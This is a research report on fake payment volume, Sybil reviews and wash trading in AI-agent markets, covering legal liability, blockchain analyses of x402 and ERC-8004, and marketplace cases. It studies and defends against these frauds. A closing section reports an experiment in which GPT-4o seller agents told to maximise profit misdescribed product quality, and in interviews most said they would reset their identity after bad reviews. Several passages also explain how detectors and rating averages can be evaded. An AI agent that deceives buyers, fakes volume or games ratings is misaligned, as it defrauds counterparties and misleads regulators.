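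It is less clear that the principle applies to software. An employee who makes wash trades has the necessary intent, and the law also holds the employer responsible. If a court decides that an AI agent can't have intent in the legal sense, there may be no violation for the operator to be responsible for. Calling the software an "agent" doesn't settle this, because in law an agent is normally a person or company that acts for someone else.

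A second approach is to treat the agent as a tool and judge operators by their own choices, such as the goals they set and the warnings they ignored. This is closer to how courts treat ordinary trading software. But it gives operators who suspect that an agent will fake volume a reason not to ask how it makes money.

A third option is to make more people register with regulators. Scopino (2015), a law review article about automated trading, recommends expanding compulsory registration and considers examining the autonomous agents behind registered firms. Registration would give investigators a name to start with, but they would still need a rule for deciding whether that person is responsible for a strategy the agent worked out for itself.

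When a company manipulates a market, Article 12(4) of the EU regulation also applies to the people who took part in the decision. If an employee only set the reward as the agent's goal and the agent chose the trades, a court would have to decide whether the employee took part in that decision.

The third operator has the best defence under US law, because nobody meant to create fake volume or avoid a genuine trade. If the operator is a broker, FINRA's rule may still require it to prevent a pattern of self-trades. Article 12(1)(a) has no exception for accidents, but a few small self-matches are unlikely to mislead anyone. A thousand self-matches might mislead other traders, and the operator would have had plenty of chances to notice them by then.

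An effects test closes the loophole for vague instructions, but it puts a larger number of honest operators at risk. A duty to monitor agents and stop repeated self-matches would be a reasonable compromise. FINRA already has a version of that duty for brokers' algorithms. Extending it to everyone with an agent would be harder, because a retail customer can't supervise software as closely as a trading firm can.

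### What US regulators have said about agents

The CFTC (2026) announced in September that it would hold a series of public meetings on new financial technology, starting on 28 October with AI and "agentic finance". EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that one of the two sessions would cover whether and how the agency's rules should apply when agents trade for market participants. The agenda included no proposals for new rules.

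CFTC chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns money from ether and spends it on groceries. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he asked whether the developer would need to register, who would be responsible for what the refrigerator did, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He said current rules assume regulators can identify every market participant and its role.

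Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade in similar ways, and that their speed could make surveillance harder. This could complicate cases under section 9(a)(1). Two strangers' agents might repeatedly enter matching orders because they react to the same news in the same way. The trades could look coordinated, but neither owner would have known about the other's order, and the section requires that knowledge. A later section of this report covers whether such behaviour could count as collusion under antitrust law.

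Selig hasn't committed the CFTC to a particular answer. According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, he promised an approach that takes account of the risks and asked the industry for suggestions.

The CFTC is also adopting AI for its own work. In April, Michael Selig said he planned to use it against fraud and insider trading (Basu, 2026, *Michael Selig Says CFTC Will Use AI To Filter Crypto Applications*). By October, he said the agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*).

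Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies use AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications. Exposure data can help investigators work out whether a trade changed anyone's risk. Communications are more useful for proving intent. For an AI agent, they could include the operator's instructions, if somebody has kept them.

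## How much AI-agent payment traffic is real

Regulators can ask a broker who owns an account, but payments between AI agents often don't go through a broker. For x402 payments, investigators usually have only the public blockchain, which doesn't show whether the seller delivered anything. Several groups used these records in 2026 to estimate how much of the traffic is real, and their results differed widely.

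### What one more payment costs

Suppose an agent wants a weather report that costs a tenth of a cent.

1. The agent requests the report from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer $0.001 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and repeats its request.
4. A facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
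5. The server sends the report.

The blockchain records only the transfer in step 4, so an operator who controls both wallets can produce the same record without sending a weather report. The operator needs some money to pass between the wallets but gets it back, and the facilitator covers the fee. The cost c in the earlier model is therefore almost zero, and even a tiny reward makes faking profitable. Public sites such as x402scan create a reward by ranking services by their number of completed payments.

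The facilitator pays a small network fee for each payment it submits. Ling and colleagues estimate that submitting the 137 million payments they studied would cost $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. After accounting for lower fees in the busiest months, they estimate $142,996, or about 0.1 cents each. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month*, an analysis by a blockchain data company, gives a cost close to the second estimate for August 2026, about a fifth of a typical 0.6-cent payment. At these rates, the facilitator would spend at least as much submitting the payment for the weather report as the seller received.

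### Finding the payments

Nothing on the blockchain labels a transfer as an x402 payment, so even counting x402 payments takes some judgement. Ling and colleagues mainly studied Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, which also developed x402. When somebody submits a USDC transfer that the owner has authorised with a signature, the USDC contract on Base records a particular event. Shops also use signed transfers, as do bridges, which move money between blockchains, so the researchers counted a transfer only if it had this event and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it.

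In the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, the study found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million. Without the list of facilitators, the count would have risen only to about 140 million, but a small number of very large transfers would have raised the value to $772 million.

One wallet received 23% of the payments, although they came from 491,587 wallets and went to 116,781. Coinbase's catalogue of paid services had 25,163 listings on Base, but these directed payments to only 811 wallets, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. Two sellers had produced 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them, so the number of listings, like the number of payments, is a poor measure of demand.

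### Which older tests still work

Ling and colleagues group the established methods for detecting fake activity into six criteria. Honest agents can meet most of them.

| Criterion | Evidence of faking in older markets | What honest agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | One owner, or one source of funds, behind both sides | A wallet company funds many customers' agents from one treasury |
| Closed loops | Accounts trade in a circle and end with unchanged balances | A purchase sends money to an outside seller |
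| Lack of economic substance | The same money circulates without reaching anyone new | A purchase gives the seller money to keep |
| Unusual amounts | Identical or round sizes, or unexpected first digits | Agents pay the same listed price again and again |
| Coordinated timing | Accounts start together and act at regular intervals | A company launches many agents at once or runs them on a schedule |
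| Exclusive partners | Accounts rarely deal with outsiders | An agent with one job buys from one service |

Like the one-dollar sales mentioned earlier, payments to a service that charges $0.001 per call all begin with 1, so they fail the Benford test. They would easily pass a test for round sizes, but an operator's $0.001 payments to itself would produce the same two results.

Payment timing is still weak evidence of fake activity. A script that serves no demand can pay at exactly the same interval for weeks, whereas an agent's purchases usually vary with its work. But some agents make real purchases on a timer. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, warns that detectors may mistake these for fakes, while fakers learn to make their payments look natural.

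The remaining test is economic substance, meaning whether value reaches a party outside the payer's control. Ling and colleagues apply it by looking for money that comes back. A return transfer is much better evidence of fake activity than shared funding. A wallet company that funds its customers' agents would not normally collect what those agents paid a seller and return it to its own treasury. A facilitator wouldn't either, because it only passes the payment to the seller named in the authorisation.

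### Three tiers of payments

To apply this test, the researchers first had to work out which wallets had the same operator. They linked wallets with the same funder only if that funder dealt almost entirely with one group, so that they wouldn't treat an exchange's customers as one operator. They also linked wallets whose addresses shared the same improbable pattern of characters, since somebody must have generated those addresses as a batch.

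They then sort each payment into one of three tiers. A payment is fictitious if a wallet pays itself, or if it occurs within a cluster that no money leaves. It is internal if payer and recipient belong to the same cluster but some of the cluster's money reaches outsiders. All other payments are unattributed. These aren't necessarily genuine, because the researchers may have missed a link.

| Tier | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
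|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within the same two seconds. Four closed clusters and some scattered self-payments made up the rest. The clusters' main receiving wallets handled $779,489, and none of it reached an outsider.

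Genuine payments total at most about $20.3 million, which counts all the internal and unattributed payments. The low estimate is $187,861, which counts only the unattributed money that went to services in Coinbase's catalogue. The rest of the unattributed money went to wallets that the researchers couldn't match to a service, which may belong to private sellers or to people with no service at all. The upper figure is more than 100 times the lower one, and blockchain data can't narrow the range. Even the lower figure may include fake payments, because a seller in the catalogue could pay itself from a wallet with no visible link to it.

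### The lnpay loop

The wallet that received 23% of all payments belongs to an operator called lnpay. A funding wallet put in $10,000 and gave 337 other wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31,551,433 payments to lnpay's main wallet, averaging about 1.3 cents each, and paid no outside sellers.

The hub received $415,765 and sent $408,848 of it (98.34%) back to the funding wallet. The remaining $6,917, or about 0.02 cents per payment, left the cluster, and Ling and colleagues treat it as the operation's net cost. Based on their two estimates of the average network fee, facilitators spent about $33,000 to $82,000 to submit the payments, at least four times what the operator spent.

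The $10,000 could only have paid for $415,765 of purchases if the same money circulated many times. Consistent with this, 99.98% of the x402 money the payer wallets received came from other wallets in the same group.

These payments are in the internal tier rather than the fictitious one because a little money did leave. Ling and colleagues make no claim about lnpay's intent or any business it may do off the blockchain. Its product page describes a payment gateway, so the transfers might be internal bookkeeping for real customers. Even so, they wouldn't be 31.6 million purchases by independent buyers.

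Two other large clusters show a similar pattern. In one, run by operators called t54 and lucyos, only 0.9% of 29.5 million payments went outside the cluster, and 70% of the payer wallets made their first payment on the same day. In the other, ainalyst, four wallets made most of the 8.9 million payments, and only 1,139 payments went outside the cluster. The ainalyst hub got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

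### How much depends on the clusters

The fictitious and internal tiers together make up 84.98% of payments. To check this figure, the researchers looked for evidence besides shared funding and found it for lnpay, t54 and ainalyst, which together account for 51% of all payments. If every internal cluster without such evidence were independent, the total would fall to 72.38%. Removing lnpay alone would reduce the 84.98% to 61.90%, and removing t54's cluster alone would reduce it to 63.37%.

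The evidence for t54 is weaker than for lnpay. Many customers might make their first payment on the day a service launches. The other signal, that t54 advertises its hub under its own web address, shows who runs the hub but not who controls the payers. Without both clusters, the internal share would be about 40%, so the conclusion that most payments are internal depends on at least one of them.

A closed cluster might also have real users. Suppose a new service gives each customer five dollars of credit from its treasury, and the customers spend it only on that service. The money returns to the treasury, so the payments look fictitious even if real people are trying the product. But the payments would be weak evidence that customers are willing to pay, because nobody spent their own money.

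The method can also miss fake payments. The three self-paying wallets got their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so the funding rule didn't link them. The researchers caught them only because payer and recipient were the same wallet. If the wallets had paid one another, their payments might well have ended up in the unattributed tier. Any operator who moves money through an exchange between rounds can hide the link between wallets in the same way.

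It may be even simpler for someone faking payments to leave the money in the receiving wallet. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that paid another 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. The recipient sent only six transactions in that period. It may be a busy seller that hasn't spent its revenue, or one person may own both wallets. Checking whether money returns to the payer can't distinguish these cases until the recipient moves the money.

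Ling and colleagues also tried to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people independently labelled 500 wallets as organic, non-organic or ambiguous from summaries of each wallet's behaviour, and the researchers trained three types of model on the 438 clear cases. A majority of the models flagged 87.82% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as non-organic. This is weak evidence, because if the labellers assumed that automatic behaviour is suspicious, models trained on their labels would flag honest agents too. The researchers kept the result out of their main figures for this reason.

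### Clocks and lifespans

Payment times provide a separate check on the tiers. For each wallet with at least 50 payments, the researchers measured how strongly its activity followed a daily rhythm. The score is 0 if payments are spread evenly over 24 hours and nearly 2 if they all come at the same time of day. The median was 0.79 for wallets paying catalogue services with no known operator, compared with 0.12 for internal clusters and 0.08 for the fictitious tier.

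They summarise the difference with the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen wallet that pays catalogue services has a stronger daily rhythm than a randomly chosen wallet from the fictitious tier 85% of the time, while an uninformative measure would give 50%. Against the internal clusters, the AUC is 0.78. Neither number is a false alarm rate, which depends on a detector's cut-off.

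A daily rhythm suggests that people are directing the purchases, possibly through honest agents. But an honest agent that works through the night would look like part of a fake fleet. A fake wallet that made 50 payments in one hour and then stopped would score almost 2, and a faker could also pause its script at night. The measure probably works best while people still closely direct most genuine buyers.

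Fakers keep using the wallets they have funded, contrary to the common assumption that they discard each one after a single use. Across Base, 73% of paying wallets were active on only one day, compared with about 2% in both the fictitious and internal tiers. Among wallets active for more than a week, 94% of fictitious wallets were still active after four weeks, compared with 80% for internal clusters and 59% for payers of catalogue services. Ordinary customers try something and move on, but a company that depends on an agent would keep it running, so a long-lived wallet is not proof of faking.

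### The day the fee began

On 1 January 2026, Coinbase's facilitator, the largest on Base, began charging a fee for each payment. If people fake payments to earn rewards, a higher cost per payment should reduce fake volume, and payments did fall sharply that day.

Ling and colleagues estimated the size of the drop by comparing the 21 days on either side of it. They made the same comparison for other important dates and for 159 days with no known event nearby, which showed how large a jump could occur by chance. These were the largest movements:

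| Date | Change in daily payments | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | +1,460,132 | Launch of the PING token |
| 13 November 2025 | +1,958,337 | Three wallets began paying themselves |
| 28 November 2025 | −1,791,905 | The same wallets stopped |
| 8 December 2025 | +646,615 | Payments surged at lnpay and t54 |
| 1 January 2026 | −683,998 | Coinbase's fee began |
| 9 June 2026 | +395,309 | One payer began paying one recipient |

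The January fall fits the theory, but several large fleets wound down within days of it, and the researchers can't tell whether the fee made the operators stop or they had planned to stop anyway. The even larger fall in November came without a new fee, so operators do sometimes stop for other reasons. Comparing Coinbase's facilitator with any that stayed free might help, since fakers avoiding the fee should have moved to the free ones.

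Before the fee, payments grew while the number of payers shrank. The number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. This isn't what we'd expect if new customers were driving the growth.

PING was different because many people paid small sums through x402 to create units of a new meme coin. Some of that money probably reached people outside the payers' control, so those payments could pass the economic test. But the payers were speculating on a token, so their purchases are weak evidence about whether agents want to buy data or computing power.

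### Why similar records yield different stories

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payment settlements worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon from May 2025. Removing wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million of likely commerce.

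Hodge then estimated how much of this commerce came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. His looser test counts wallets whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in price. His stricter test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.62 million, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million.

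His lower figure is close to the $187,861 that Ling and colleagues traced to catalogue services, but the two numbers measure different things. A count of genuine demand includes an honest customer who buys weather data with a fixed script and excludes a fake buyer run by an AI model, whereas a count of agents does the reverse. As described, the three screens would also keep lnpay's payments, because 337 wallets paid its hub.

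The two analyses also treat prices in opposite ways. Ling and colleagues see repeated small payments as normal for an honest agent using a metered service. Hodge assumes that an agent will explore and pay different prices, although he admits that this may exclude many agents with a single job. The wallet that Bitquery found paying one recipient at 183,820 different prices would easily pass the price part of his test. Varied prices seem a poor way to identify agents and an even worse way to identify genuine demand.

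Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics firm, is much more optimistic. In its October report, it counted 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). The typical time between a wallet's first deposit and first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Chainalysis takes these changes as evidence that developers are giving agents budgets for continuing work.

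That could be true, but an operator who funds a fleet and starts it immediately would produce the same figures. The fictitious and internal wallets on Base also lasted unusually long. Repeat deposits show that somebody wants a wallet to keep paying, but not whether the recipient is independent. To support the stronger claim, Chainalysis would need to show that deposits were also becoming more common among wallets that pay outside sellers.

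An earlier Chainalysis study describes wallets that first send money to themselves as testers, an innocent explanation for self-payments, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The study found that the share of these wallets that went on to pay someone else had quadrupled in six months. Many self-paying wallets can be testers even though the three that paid themselves 27.1 million times made 98% of all self-payments on Base.

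The choice to count payments or dollars matters just as much. More than 87% of the payments in the October report were for less than 10 cents, whereas payments of a dollar or more made up 95% of the value in the earlier study. Both figures could be accurate, even though they suggest markets for purchases of different sizes.

The total of 138.5 million and the 136.7 million that Ling and colleagues counted are probably similar only because the two counts used different rules about what to include. Ling and colleagues' period ended more than three months earlier, and Bitquery counted 9.7 million payments on Base in August alone.

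Definitions affect the dollar totals even more. Bitquery's headline figure of $2.6 billion for August includes every signed USDC transfer on five blockchains, and almost nine-tenths of that money went through one bridge. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives two estimates for the same 30 days, $24 million and about $3 million, and says that removing wash trades would reduce the total further. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a widely used kind of blockchain data set, labels the payments as commerce with high confidence, so anyone who adds up that category will count a wallet's payments to itself as sales.

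Estimates that remove fake payments differ too. *Opening bell*, a newsletter from the crypto custody firm Copper, attributes 44% of the total across Base and Solana to wallets on Base that paid themselves during November. After removing those wallets and one dominant wallet on Solana, it estimates genuine settlement on Base at around $29 million. This is well above the $20.3 million ceiling that Ling and colleagues calculated for the period they studied.

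## Fake agents and fake reviews in agent marketplaces

A payment record doesn't show whether the seller delivered anything, so an agent choosing among, say, 500 translation sellers it has never used needs other evidence. Human reviewers can't vet thousands of new services fast enough to keep a list of approved sellers current. The agent could pay an evaluator to check the work, but Ramji and colleagues note that the fee can far exceed the price of a one-cent purchase. Usage is a poor guide to what buyers want, even when nobody is faking it. In Ramji and colleagues' test of 813 buyers, the seller with the most usage was the one the buyer chose next only 3.7% of the time.

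Another option is to read reviews. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for publishing agents' identities and reviews on a blockchain. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it, according to Singh (2026), and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores reviews. The validation registry would hold independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had launched it on the main blockchains by May.

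A buyer's agent would look up a translator, read its file and reviews, buy a translation and post a review. Each review contains a number, up to two tags that indicate what the number measures, and an optional link to a file that can include proof of payment.

### Many identities, few services

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

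| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

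The paper's abstract describes the services as live, but the researchers only checked whether the file listed a service. The share of agents that would answer a request may be lower.

People may reserve an identity before their agent is ready, so an identity without a service isn't necessarily fake. The platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred almost all of them to different addresses. Other registrations look mass-produced. For example, 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same description of a trading agent with only the name changed.

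*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covered more networks at a later date, counting 386,665 identities and 527,270 reviews on 26 networks on 3 August. Only 5.4% of the identities listed a service that uses MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the reviews, while Base had about 10% of the identities and 79% of the reviews. The paper treats reviews as a sign that people use the reputation system but doesn't test whether they are genuine, so Base's average of ten reviews per identity could come from active customers or from a few scripts.

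The two studies can't be combined to measure growth. Jin and colleagues found 11,705 reviews on BNB Smart Chain in August, less than half the number Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. Nobody can delete a review from the blockchain, so the total should not have fallen. Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public interface, which may leave out some records.

Most agents have no reputation. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewer by June, and another 4% had only one.

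### What a good rating costs

The ERC-8004 contract, the program that runs the registry, has one rule against self-promotion. An agent's owner, and anyone the owner has authorised to manage it, can't review it. But the contract only checks the reviewer's address, so the owner can send a little money to a new wallet and post the review from there.

An earlier design of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required the supplier to authorise each customer to leave feedback. This would have kept strangers from attacking a supplier's rating, but a dishonest supplier could still have authorised its own wallets. A later draft of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, states that Sybil attacks remain possible with this check. The contracts now in use have dropped the check, so a rival can also post a bad review without buying anything.

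That draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The current contracts accept almost any number, which makes a plain average very easy to move. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, an attacker can change the average to any target τ with one review of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

Suppose a translator has three reviews that average 40. One review of 240 raises the average to 90. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Additional honest reviews don't protect the agent, because the attacker can enter a larger number.

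Capping review scores at 100 would stop this but not ordinary ballot stuffing. With the cap, an attacker needs n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect reviews to raise the average of n existing reviews from m to τ. The translator would need 15, which would cost about four cents on Base. For the typical agent in the study, one perfect review was enough to reach 90.

Under the standard, buyers should choose which reviewers to count, so they don't have to use the plain average. An explorer from Quicknode (2026) ignores scores outside the range of 0 to 100 and tags that don't look like ratings. A median would also be harder to move, since an attacker would need roughly as many fake reviews as there are honest ones. That helps an agent with 1,552 reviews, but rated agents on Base have only 4.3 on average, and five fake reviews cost about 1.4 cents.

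Even honest scores can be hard to compare. On Ethereum, some reviewers using the tag "review" seem to have scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 lowers the average. Hundreds of records on Base contain agents' reported revenue instead of ratings.

There is little money to steal so far. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents, but that is still 259 times the cost of a review. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting it.

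### Who writes the reviews?

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's funding. A new wallet usually needs currency for network fees, so they identified the account that first sent it some. They followed these links back to the original source and grouped reviewers who shared one, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains. They ignored funders that were smart contracts, because many unrelated people may use the same contract.

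Unlike Ling and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues don't describe a safeguard for exchange customers, so the rule could group strangers who withdrew their first ether from the same exchange wallet. They don't report a false alarm rate either.

The rule can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. This is some of the clearest evidence of automated reviewing in the study, but the rule as described would skip these wallets because a contract funded them.

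Coordinated reviews aren't always false. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the total. Most of their scores were 70, which would be unusual if they were trying to promote agents. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged ones lowered the typical score by about nine points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some of these reviewers could be automated rating services that use several wallets.

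The flagged reviews on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. They raised the typical score by 11 points, and by about 16 for agents that listed a service, which are the ones a buyer might choose. If the rule had only caught strangers who used the same exchange, we wouldn't expect them to give higher scores. The mixed scales could explain part of the increase, though.

There are reasons to distrust these ratings even without the funding rule. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain had no proof of payment and no link to a task. About 94% of reviewers on Base had never made the kind of signed USDC transfer that x402 normally uses, although some may have reviewed free services or paid in another way. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no registration file. Among 159 agents reviewed on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05),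 which is hard to explain if the scores measure quality.

Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the standard's proposers and revised the paper after they replied. The standard leaves scoring and protection against Sybil identities to other developers.

### Reports from two marketplaces

Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents sell services to one another, published an account of apparent wash trading on its site. On 2 March 2026, two days after the marketplace opened, a seller named Revenue Cell 27b3 listed 15 services at a cent per call. In under four hours, 30 buyer accounts made 6,039 calls to those services and bought nothing from anyone else. Someone had created four of the accounts within two seconds and eight others within 34 seconds. All the other sellers combined had 242 calls.

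The seller received 95% of each payment. If one operator owned both sides, the calls cost it about $3 in fees, plus a $5 deposit that Agoragentic later confiscated. Agoragentic also emptied the accounts, so the loss may have been larger. The seller had earned the marketplace's "Audited" status after 100 successful calls, and those calls would have cost such an operator about five cents in fees.

This account comes from one company and includes no reply from the seller. Its breakdown of the calls adds up to 6,052 instead of 6,039. The timing and the exclusive purchases make a single operator likely, but evidence that the seller's money returned to the buyers would be stronger, as with x402 payments.

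Agoragentic had already written five fraud detectors, including one for clusters of Sybil identities, but had not scheduled them to run. It has since turned them on. It also now counts only successful calls and excludes banned accounts from its public figures, which it says would have prevented the inflated reputation entirely. But nearly all of the seller's calls were successful, so counting only successful calls would have removed few of them, and excluding banned accounts helps only after somebody has caught them.

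The case against some sellers on Virtuals is weaker. degenpepe7's *Add wash trading detection*, the complaint about the ACP leaderboard mentioned at the start of this report, describes some top-earning agents with thousands of sales but only one or two buyers. Those buyers could belong to the sellers, or they could be agents that place orders for many users. The complaint doesn't trace the money, which leaves both explanations open. A public copy shows no reply from Virtuals, though the project introduced its Agent Score after reports of manipulation.

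The user suggests giving more weight to the number of distinct buyers. Revenue Cell had 30 buyers and 6,039 calls, so its ratio of buyers to calls would be 0.005, which the user classifies as "wash trading". But if its operator had opened a new account for every three calls, the ratio would be 0.33 and the seller would earn a "Legit" badge. That would take about 2,000 accounts, which the operator could have created in 17 minutes at the fastest rate Agoragentic recorded.

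### Repairs that a self-paying operator can pass

**Verified payments.** Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to a verifiable payment or task. This would exclude most of the reviews now on Base, and a rival would have to buy something before posting reviews to lower a competitor's rating. But an operator that pays itself also has real receipts. Revenue Cell's buyers, for example, paid for their calls and would have passed this check.

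Reviews that declare a payment are hard to judge. So far, only 770 reviews on Base do, and the funding rule flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment doesn't indicate whether a review is genuine, because reviewers can enter whatever they like. However, 668 of these reviews cite real payments into the account where ACP holds buyers' money until a job is done. Some reviewers may have copied other people's payment references. Otherwise, either operators were paying themselves or the rule was flagging real customers.

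A payment requirement could also exclude honest buyers. On the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, one developer describes companies whose agents pay through a custodian, a firm that holds their money and signs their transactions, so the payment comes from the custodian's address rather than the agent's. The seller can be just as hard to identify, because several agents may share a wallet and ACP's holding account mixes payments for all of them.

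**Limits on each reviewer.** A cap on each reviewer would stop cases like the one on Base where a single reviewer posted 1,181 reviews of the same agent, but it wouldn't stop the 80 wallets that each reviewed ten agents once. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest capping each funding source instead, and banning reviews from wallets that share a funding source with the agent's owner. These rules would catch a careless operator, but a more careful one could get around them by funding its wallets from several exchanges. The cap might also force thousands of honest customers of one exchange to share the influence of a single reviewer.

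Several developers on the discussion thread want suppliers to post a deposit that they lose if they cheat a customer. The builder of AgentBond, a system running on a test network, proposes to base reputation on completed jobs, the money involved and lost disputes, and says this can't be faked because every event is on the blockchain. But an operator could hire its own agent 30 times, reusing the same money, and never open a dispute. The agent would have a perfect record, and the operator would get the deposit back.

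**Checks on delivery.** AgentChain, another project on the thread, lets anyone challenge the result of a computing job for at least 24 hours, and a worker who gave a wrong result loses a deposit. This could protect buyers from sellers who don't do the work, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted the work. An operator can have one agent translate a page correctly for another and throw the translation away. Revenue Cell's services returned valid responses, and an AI reviewer approved all 15 listings. Challenges also work better for computations with a definite answer than for translations or market summaries, where two good results can differ.

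An operator that pays itself would have more trouble with a rule that counts only customers who are independent of the seller. Agoragentic says it may require distinct outside buyers before promoting a seller, but it would still have to identify which buyers are outsiders. The payment-based ratings described earlier don't require this, because an operator can raise its rating only by spending money at somebody else's business.

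## What AI agents do in market experiments

We can't tell from the records of agent marketplaces whether an operator told its agents to fake sales or the agents thought of it themselves. Researchers can tell in an experiment because they write the instructions. In experiments so far, agents told only to make money have lied about their products, and trading programs rewarded only for profit seem to have learned to manipulate prices. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that rewards trading volume, so we don't know whether agents would also trade with themselves to collect that reward.

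### Sellers who could lie about quality

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online shop with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers ran each version of the market five times, for ten rounds each time. They told the sellers that their sole objective was to maximise their total profit.

A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. A seller could make $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one. Nobody told the sellers to do this, but their instructions allowed them to advertise any quality and listed the profit from a false description next to the profits from honest ones.

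Sellers misdescribed an average of 131.6 units per run, or 26.2% of what they listed. In the paper's comparison with a second market design, the figure for the same kind of market is only 45.8 units, about 13% of sales, so the rate is uncertain.

Both figures are far below what pure profit-seeking would produce. Buyers bought everything on offer, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings. With a budget of $18 a round, a seller could earn $54 from nine misdescribed units, compared with $16 from four honestly described high-quality ones. If all ten sellers had cheated this way in every round, they would have earned $5,400 per run. In the comparison runs they earned $1,234, less than the $1,600 they could have made by selling only honestly described high-quality products. The sellers didn't know that everything would sell, and their instructions said that good ratings might attract buyers,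 so they may have been cautious rather than honest.

In the second market design, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a seller who lies expects to make 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly when p is above 0.25. Misdescribed units fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Like the deposits in the previous section, the stake wouldn't deter an operator that buys from itself.

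Lei and colleagues also sent sellers bad news about rising fees, a price war or unpaid debts. In markets with ratings alone, sellers then misdescribed only 7.4 to 9.8 units per run. These versions also let sellers talk to one another, so the bad news may not have caused the difference.

None of this is wash trading. Sellers couldn't buy their own products or write their own reviews, although they could escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

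### What sellers said they would do

The study's headline figures come from interviews with the sellers. In every round, the researchers asked each seller five questions outside the market, each with a choice between an exploitative and a compliant answer. They kept the interviews out of the sellers' memories so that the questions wouldn't affect later decisions. "Manipulation intent" is the share of exploitative answers.

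| Weakness of the rating system | What the question asked | Exploitative answers |
|---|---|---|
| New sellers have no history | Will you sell low quality while buyers are uncertain about you? | 43.4% |
| Ratings appear late | Will you act dishonestly before buyers find out? | 16.2% |
| Cheap sales can build a reputation | Will you cut prices to gain good ratings quickly? | 23.2% |
| Sellers can change identity | With many bad reviews, will you start again with a clean record? | 63.4% |
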